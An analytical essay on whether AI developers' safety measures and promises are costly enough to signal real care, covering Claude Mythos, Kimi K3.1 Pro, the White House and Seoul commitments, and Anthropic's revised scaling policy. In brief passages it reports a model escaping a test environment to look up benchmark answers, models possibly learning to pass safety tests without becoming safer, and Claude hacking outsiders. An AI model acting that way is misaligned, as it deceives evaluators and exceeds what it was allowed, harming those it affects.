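Chemical companies could satisfy the Responsible Care codes cheaply, and membership did little to distinguish the cleaner firms. Some of the measures AI developers take cost far more than signing a commitment, such as hiring people to attack their own models or holding back a finished product. How much an outsider can learn from such a measure depends on when the developer pays for it and whether it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one.

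### Four kinds of cost

CSET's 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* describes four kinds of costly signal that governments and companies can use to show what they intend to do with AI.

A sender ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test AI models. The sender loses something only if it later breaks its word, so a careless developer loses more, provided that somebody catches it.

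The sender pays a sunk cost at the start and can't recover it. CSET's examples include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Like the expensive safety programme in the earlier example, a testing facility costs careful and careless developers the same. It also gives a developer no reason to behave well afterwards, because the money is gone however the developer behaves.

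The sender pays installment costs in the future, whatever it does. *Demonstrating Restraint*, the 2026 paper on promises between states, takes an example from Quek, who devised the fourfold division. A country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend an ally pays a sunk cost for construction and then installments for upkeep. CSET's AI examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that track how data centres use their chips. Each payment costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, though outsiders may notice if the payments stop.

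With a reducible cost, the sender pays at the start but can recover part of the money later, depending on how it behaves. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but cut a country's losses if it goes to war. For AI, CSET suggests investing in more interpretable models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. Suppose this research costs any developer 12 and trust is again worth 10. A careful developer uses the research to find faults before release and saves 7 on accidents and repairs, so its net cost is 5. A careless developer that never looks at the results pays the full 12, which is more than the trust is worth, so it would do better not to start. The signal fails if the careless developer can recover the 7 another way, such as by using the research to make its product more popular.

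CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A minister may lose an election for breaking a public promise, but a company may lose nothing if its customers don't care about the promise.

### What the main measures cost

Developers don't seem to publish what they spend on individual safety measures, and the few public figures come mostly from outsiders. A dash in the table means that no figure appears to be public.

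| Measure | Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does a careless developer pay more? | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Tied hands | When it breaks the pledge | Only if somebody catches it | — |
| Safety framework | Tied hands | Mostly when it breaks the framework | Only if somebody catches it | — |
| System card | Sunk | Before release | Only if bad results hurt it | — |
| Red-teaming | Sunk, again for each model | Before release | Only if it has to fix what testers find | — |
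| Outside testing | Sunk, plus the risk of bad publicity | Before or after release | Probably, if the testers publish | $84 million a year, a proposed government budget |
| Security for model weights | Installment | Continuously | Hardly | — |
| Filters on a model's answers | Installment | With every query | Hardly | Roughly 1 to 10 per cent of computing costs |
| Safety staff and computing power | Installment, partly reducible | Continuously | Only if it makes less use of the results | — |
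| Delayed release | Lost sales | For each month of delay | Somewhat | — |
| Withheld model | Lost sales | As long as it withholds the model | Somewhat | — |

A system card costs only as much as the work behind it, and its length is a poor guide to that cost. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Careful and careless developers would pay red-teamers the same fee, so any difference in cost comes from the repairs and delays that follow.

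Extra testing can even weaken the evidence that a model is safe. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to steer the training towards passing. nostalgebraist infers that the company continued until a version passed enough tests, then released it. Any model produced this way would pass most of the tests, even if it had learned to pass them without becoming safer. An outsider would learn more from a single round of tests not used in training.

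Outside testing avoids this problem if the testers keep their tests secret. A careless developer also has most to fear from it, because the developer can't edit the findings. But taxpayers may bear much of the expense. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year for all its work. Testers also don't always need the developer's cooperation. CAISI and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, six days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled that model. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so an outside test may reveal nothing about the developer's attitude. A developer reveals more by giving testers the model before launch, or access to its training records.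 CNAS (2025), another American think tank, expects voluntary sharing of information with the government to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive for companies.

When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in 2025, it added security and filters to protect against help with biological weapons. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* gives one rough estimate of about 1 per cent for the extra computing. Another rough estimate puts the filters at about 4 per cent of the cost of running the model, and perhaps nearer 10. On a hypothetical computing bill of $1 billion a year, these estimates range from $10 million to $100 million. The article calls the cost of better security for the model's weights modest but gives no figure. A careless developer would also want to protect its weights, since a thief who takes them gets the product. Strong security is therefore better evidence that a company values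 its property than that it worries about terrorists.

Salaries and computing power for safety research probably cost much more, but it's hard to say what counts as safety spending. For example, staff who train a model to follow instructions make it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic named the teams that required extra hiring for its third safety level, but to estimate the cost, outsiders would also need to know the number of people and roughly what they would otherwise have been doing.

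Delaying or withholding a model is different because the developer gives up sales. A careful developer minds losing those sales less than a careless one does, because it also values preventing harm. The decision should therefore be a good signal that a developer is careful, but in each of the best-known cases the developer may have had something else to gain.

### Claude in 2022 and the GPT-4 system card

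Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but didn't release Claude until March 2023. CSET counted the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging the rushed releases that followed ChatGPT. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. The label doesn't fit perfectly, because Anthropic could end the losses at any time by releasing the model.

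CSET contrasted this with the system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, also in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received the card well, but CSET judged it less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had hurried to catch up, with Google creating a "green lane" to release products faster. An outsider who knew this had good reason to give the ChatGPT launch more weight than the system card. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the criticism did not come from a rival.

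The contrast is less clear than CSET suggested. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before the launch. If holding back a trained model counts as a sacrifice, OpenAI made one too. The difference is that OpenAI had another popular product on sale for much of that time and Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, retold the story in 2026 on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said the company had worried about setting off an arms race and lost the lead in the market by waiting. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his view that "probably the world gained a few months". Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to join it. This fits his stated reason, but it also limited how much the company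 was willing to lose.

The story is now good publicity for Anthropic, whatever the motive was in 2022. Another possible reason for the delay is that Anthropic, then a young company, might have struggled to find the computing power for millions of users. More importantly, the delay looks like a large sacrifice now because everyone knows how popular ChatGPT became. OpenAI itself had planned ChatGPT as a fairly low-key "research preview". If Anthropic expected equally little from a chatbot, it thought it was giving up very little, and the delay shows only that it was willing to make that small sacrifice.

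Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have seen the delay while it was happening, so publicity is an unlikely motive for the original decision to delay. This is the best reason to take Amodei's account seriously. But the same secrecy means that outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's word about how finished the model was.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wrote in the card that it had decided against a public release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a system card without offering the model for sale. Anthropic shared the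 model through Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies that would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers Anthropic's decision to withhold general access to the model a real sacrifice. With general access, anyone with a credit card could have found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic could in theory have exploited those flaws itself, and he writes that "great power was on offer, and that power was refused". He says the only earlier model that a developer had at first withheld completely was OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

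But Anthropic still earned some income from the model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page by Claude Fast, which sells tools for Claude users, lists 12 founding partners and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure. They paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic's staff also benefited from the model. They began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to a summary of the card that is also titled *Claude Mythos Preview*.

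The wait for a public version was also short. According to *Behold Mythos!*, by June Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, to the public. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, two-fifths of what the partners had paid for the preview. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, still warns that releasing models this capable to the public carries risks. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost during the wait of about two months.

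A company with no interest in safety could also have had reasons to limit the release of Mythos. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is a memorable way to advertise the next one. If Mythos was expensive to run, as its price suggests, Anthropic may not have had the computing power to offer it to everybody. Selling a scarce product to a few customers at a high price can be a sensible way to introduce it. And if criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new regulation.

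The Glasswing partners can check Anthropic's claim about how dangerous the model was. If they use the model to find and repair serious flaws, Anthropic was right. Those results would be hard to fake, but they would be evidence of the model's abilities and wouldn't show which of the possible reasons led Anthropic to withhold it.

### When a sacrifice also pays

Suppose withholding a model costs any developer 12 in lost sales and earns it trust worth 10. A careful developer values the harm it avoids at 5, which lowers its net cost to 7. That is less than the trust is worth, so it withholds the model. A careless developer, which puts no value on avoiding harm, would lose 12 to gain 10, so it sells the model. An outsider can tell the two apart by whether they withhold the model.

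If withholding also gives either developer a benefit of 4 through publicity, higher prices for a few customers and less risk of lawsuits, the careless developer's net cost falls from 12 to 8. Both developers then withhold the model, so the outsider learns nothing from the decision.

Outsiders usually can't tell how large these private benefits are. Suppose four in ten developers are careful and would all withhold the model, and half of the careless ones would gain enough privately to withhold it too. The chance that a developer is careful then rises from 40 per cent to about 57 per cent once it withholds the model. Withholding is therefore some evidence of care, but far less than the size of the sacrifice suggests.

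A profitable safety measure can still be a good signal if only careful developers profit from it, as with the earlier test regime. Publicity doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because both benefit equally from a newspaper headline.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing company, removed a capability from a model instead of holding the model back. It planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro with open weights, so that anyone could download, run and modify it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

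Moonshot then measured how the removals affected performance on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must make the program run code that the model chooses. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

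The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier welcomes the comparison as a rare one and suggests asking other developers for the same figures. He also points out that an 81 per cent success rate is still high for a model that anybody can download.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's figures, the removals lowered the model's score from above to below the 85.7 per cent scored by V4.1-Flash, a model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. The removals therefore roughly achieved that aim, at least among open models.

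The commercial cost was probably small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who wanted a model for programming still got a very good one, though some who wanted to check their own software for flaws may have lost a little. Keeping the weights private would have been a larger sacrifice, but it might not have suited Moonshot anyway. In July, three days after unveiling K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving away the weights may make practical sense, since other organisations can then run the model on their own machines.

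Legal risk is another possible motive. AsiaOne notes that a week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have changed its training before the proposal appeared, so the proposal can't have prompted the change unless the company knew about it in advance. Pressure from abroad began earlier. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

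Moonshot also had a competitive reason to publish a reduction in hacking skill. According to The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, a few leading developers had been describing open models as a danger and their own closed models as the defence. Publishing the reduction helps answer those competitors, and it would help a company that didn't care about hacking just as much.

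Still, Moonshot exposed itself to more checking than most developers do. Anyone with the weights can measure how well the released model hacks. To confirm how much Moonshot gave up, they would also need the version that scored 90.5 per cent, which Moonshot did not release. Because users can modify open weights, someone with suitable data could also try to train the missing skills back in.

### When the prize outgrows the penalty

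*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Companies that make promises about future models also face the difficulties it describes.

One problem, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a sender that later becomes much more powerful. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 9 was enough to deter a developer from making a promise it meant to break. If a new model later makes breaking the promise worth 100, that penalty no longer deters the developer. The paper adds that very rapid economic growth could make today's large sums look small.

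The type shift problem is that a sender can change after it sends a signal. Standard signalling models assume that a careful sender stays careful, but governments replace their officials, companies get new executives and investors, and people change their minds. If one careful developer in ten became careless each year and none changed back, only about 59 per cent would still be careful after five years. An expensive signal from 2022 would then be a poor guide to how careful the same company is in 2027. The paper suggests that continuing diplomacy can help between states because it renews the evidence.

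These problems weaken all four kinds of signal. Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from appearing harmless. If the signal works, the aggressive state avoids a war now and can still dominate its rivals later, so it will bear any cost that a restrained state would. A careless developer may likewise gain more than a careful one from keeping regulators away, since it has more plans that they would stop.

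A tied-hands commitment depends on an audience that is willing to punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. A company's customers and shareholders might also forgive a broken promise if it gave them a better product. AI developers have broken and revised promises, and these cases are some evidence of whether customers and shareholders do forgive them.

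The paper presents reducible costs as more promising, such as a deposit that the sender recovers only if it keeps its word. A deposit doesn't rely on anyone disapproving if the sender breaks its word. But it has to be worth more than the sender could gain by cheating, which may be an enormous sum, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

A more ambitious approach, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, is to make cheating impossible. A country might build AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or that reliably refuse to use them. Moonshot's removals were a small attempt at the first, and their limited effect illustrates the paper's warning that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ones. Outsiders would also have to confirm that the country had no secret system without the restriction. Even a restricted system might help invent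 a weapon or build an unrestricted successor.

According to the paper, restraint may still work. Rivals who are unsure whether the United States would ever attack them need less reassurance than rivals who expect it, and several weak measures together may be enough. An AI developer also has one advantage in making its commitments believable, because a government can fine it or stop it selling a model for as long as that government remains stronger than the developer. A state with overwhelming power might escape any punishment by other countries.

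## Have AI developers done what their safety documents promised?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them a year later. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models before release, to protect the models' weights and to report what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was 53.3 per cent.

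### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. One question was whether the company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. A main cause of disagreement was vague wording in the commitments, such as "advance privacy", which leaves unclear what a company must do.

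OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 questions), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92.2 per cent. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and got credit without doing anything. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure is possible given the companies' individual scores.

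A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero for security. OpenAI and Microsoft got credit for stating that they had secure research environments and controlled access to them. Any company could therefore raise its score by publishing an existing internal policy, or a new one that nobody followed. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but for each security question at least one company had published enough to earn a yes.

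The commitments also covered only some models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company that never built one could sign and have almost nothing to do. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The researchers scored each company's main model under either version, so a company could score low without having broken a promise.

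A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit with the first group's ordinary business. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave official testers access to their models. Responsible Care also worked best where its members had their own reasons to comply.

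### What the Seoul signatories published

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check. By METR's count, at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no published policy in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

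A framework takes little work to write, so failing to publish one counts against a company more than publishing one counts in its favor. A company can still have an innocent reason for not publishing. Inflection, one of the original signatories, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and stopped competing to build the most capable models.

The signatories also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight policies, and Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks they assessed between 8 and 35 per cent. Most signatories did produce a document, but many of the documents did not say when the developer would halt development, which is the commitment that would cost the most to carry out.

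The Future of Life Institute's safety index relies more on expert judgement. A panel of outside reviewers gives each company letter grades based on public material and the companies' survey answers. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got D or D−. No company scored above D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. In the summer 2026 edition, the reviewers complained of "weak teeth" even at the companies with the fullest frameworks.

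A single web page can change a checklist answer from no to yes more easily than it can impress an expert panel. But both studies ranked the same three companies highest, and those three also publish a great deal about safety. Because both studies draw heavily on what the companies wrote, their agreement doesn't show whether these companies are the most careful or the best documented.

### Four ways a promise can turn out

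Looking at individual promises avoids some of this difficulty, because outsiders can compare the exact words with later events. A developer may keep a promise, break it, or rewrite it before it applies, and sometimes outsiders cannot find out which.

Suppose again that four in ten developers are careful, and that each has promised to do something expensive. The table uses invented probabilities to show what an outsider should conclude from each outcome.

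| Outcome | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Broken | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Rewritten before it applied | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Impossible to check | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Keeping a promise made in a safety document is good evidence that an AI developer is careful only when the promise is expensive to keep. Breaking such a promise is the worst sign, because careful developers rarely do it.

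A rewritten promise is harder to interpret. A careful developer may rewrite a promise after discovering that keeping it would be impossible or harmful, while a careless one may do so because keeping it would soon become expensive. If both types rewrote their promises equally often, an outsider could not use a rewrite to tell them apart.

If careful and careless developers are equally likely to make a promise that nobody can check, the promise does not change the outsider's 40 per cent estimate that a developer is careful. If careless developers were twice as likely as careful ones to make such a promise, the estimate would fall to 25 per cent.

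### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic's policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company put this protection in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had no proof that the model was this capable. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not prove the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

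Anthropic could have used this uncertainty as an excuse to wait, but it paid for the extra computing that its filters needed. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the system was that dangerous. Both companies kept an if-then promise at some cost when outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach. This is among the better public evidence of care, although the safeguards also protect the companies from lawsuits and scandal.

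However, Anthropic relaxed the security half of its promise eight days before the release. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. The earlier list left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one left out all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

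Anthropic kept its promise about filters but rewrote part of its promise about security. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. Few employees could have stolen the model anyway. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier instead of the week before the rule took effect.

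### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Few safety promises have included a number, and every team in the company wanted computing power.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune magazine then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

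When five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that the 20 per cent was always meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same in public. But the 2023 announcement had described the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment. Safety work across the company could include much more, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway.

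The number is also ambiguous. Twenty per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. The company has acquired far more since then, so that amount is now a much smaller share of the total and the promise has become easier to keep. Altman's later version, "at least 20% of the computing resources", could mean a fifth of everything the company has, which would be a much larger amount.

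If the reports are right, OpenAI broke the promise that its superalignment team thought it had made. The wider promise runs until July 2027, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it has used for safety or what it counts as safety. They should hold that silence somewhat against the company, because OpenAI could support its claim by releasing one percentage and the method behind it, and would have good reason to do so if the percentage were impressive.

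### System cards that came late

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports, including safety test results, for "all new significant model public releases". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model. Within days anyone could use it for free, but Google did not publish a safety report until mid-April, and the first version was only a few pages long.

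Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

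Other developers also published system or model cards late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later.

None of these is a clear breach. The White House commitment set no deadline, and words such as "significant" let the company decide which models count. But when Gemini was released, a powerful model was in public use without a published report. Calling it experimental did not change how people could use or misuse it.

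The delay also reduces what the report can prove. If a developer has to finish the report before it can sell the model, a bad result may hold up the launch. A report published three weeks after the launch could describe tests the developer ran in good time or tests it rushed through afterwards, and outsiders had no way to tell which Google had done. Google may well have tested in good time, and the delay may have meant only that writing the report was a low priority.

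### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The company wrote that the safety-level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment", as GovAI records, and said it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

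From the start, Anthropic's safety policy allowed exceptions, and the second version broadened them. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was near. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act. GovAI found this clause in a footnote.

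Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry measures. The strongest security standard Anthropic had been working towards, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

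Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model already has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Anthropic would lose the least by waiting in these situations, because a leader can pause without being overtaken, and a company gives up less by being careful when its competitors are all careful too. Keeping the old promise would have required the greatest sacrifice, and been most informative, when a less careful competitor was close behind.

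Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politics had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research institute RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

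These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, the least careful would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence. But Anthropic knew about this competition in 2023, when the promise was helping its reputation. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the scientist Heidy Khlaaf as saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

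The GovAI researchers began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's rule change but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they thought an honest change was better than a promise it would not have kept. They also saw a danger in keeping the old rule, since a company that has to stop when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had added public Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models used only inside the company. But they wrote that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it released very capable models.

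One less famous change may matter as much as the pause. Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The new policy drops that threshold. The remaining threshold is much higher: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Even then, the policy presents the case for safety as a recommendation to the industry. By October, critics were pointing out that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic's models would have reached the removed threshold before the remaining one, though the 26 per cent figure doesn't show that Claude could replace a junior researcher.

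Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless competitors carried on, had "not yet arisen". This means Anthropic rewrote its promise before it applied, and nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it. The Seoul pledge is a harder problem for Anthropic, because there it agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds, but then the pledge would not bind any of them.

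Frequent rewriting also weakens promises that have not changed. In the earlier example, a developer that never meant to comply gained 10 in trust, less 1 for publishing its promise and 9 for the expected penalty, so it gained nothing overall. If it can rewrite the promise just before it applies, it avoids the penalty and loses only 2 in trust, which leaves it 7 ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and it had used that right before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Each change had a reason, but together they are grounds for reading any Anthropic promise about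 distant models as a statement of its present intentions.

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that three of them had weakened theirs by that summer. Anthropic's example can't be the whole explanation, because in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor.

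Anthropic at least announced the new policy, explained it at length and published a log of earlier changes, so outsiders could see what it had given up. Its current promises will be harder to check. The goals in its new safety roadmap are not binding, and the company grades its own progress towards them. Each year a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the very high threshold for speeding up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

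### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses safety branding to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

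*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics among the signatories. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 names by 24 November. The number of names is weak evidence, because signing takes almost no effort and some signatories run AI companies. Their variety is somewhat better evidence, because these people share few interests.

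The charge about safety pledges is accurate except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic announced the change on its own website. The word fits the insider rule of May 2025 a little better. The conclusion that Anthropic is not safe is also compatible with the safety index, where Anthropic's C+ tied for the highest grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement.

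Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also said its scaling policy set out when to slow development. Since February, Anthropic had promised in that policy to slow down only in the two situations described above.

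Dario Amodei gave a fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions, including its new scaling policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including the draft law and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. He mainly argued that Anthropic had to be among the leaders to raise standards for everyone, and that its costly actions for safety far outweighed Calvin's list. He cited its support for California's safety law, its filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, a dispute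 with the US Department of War and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

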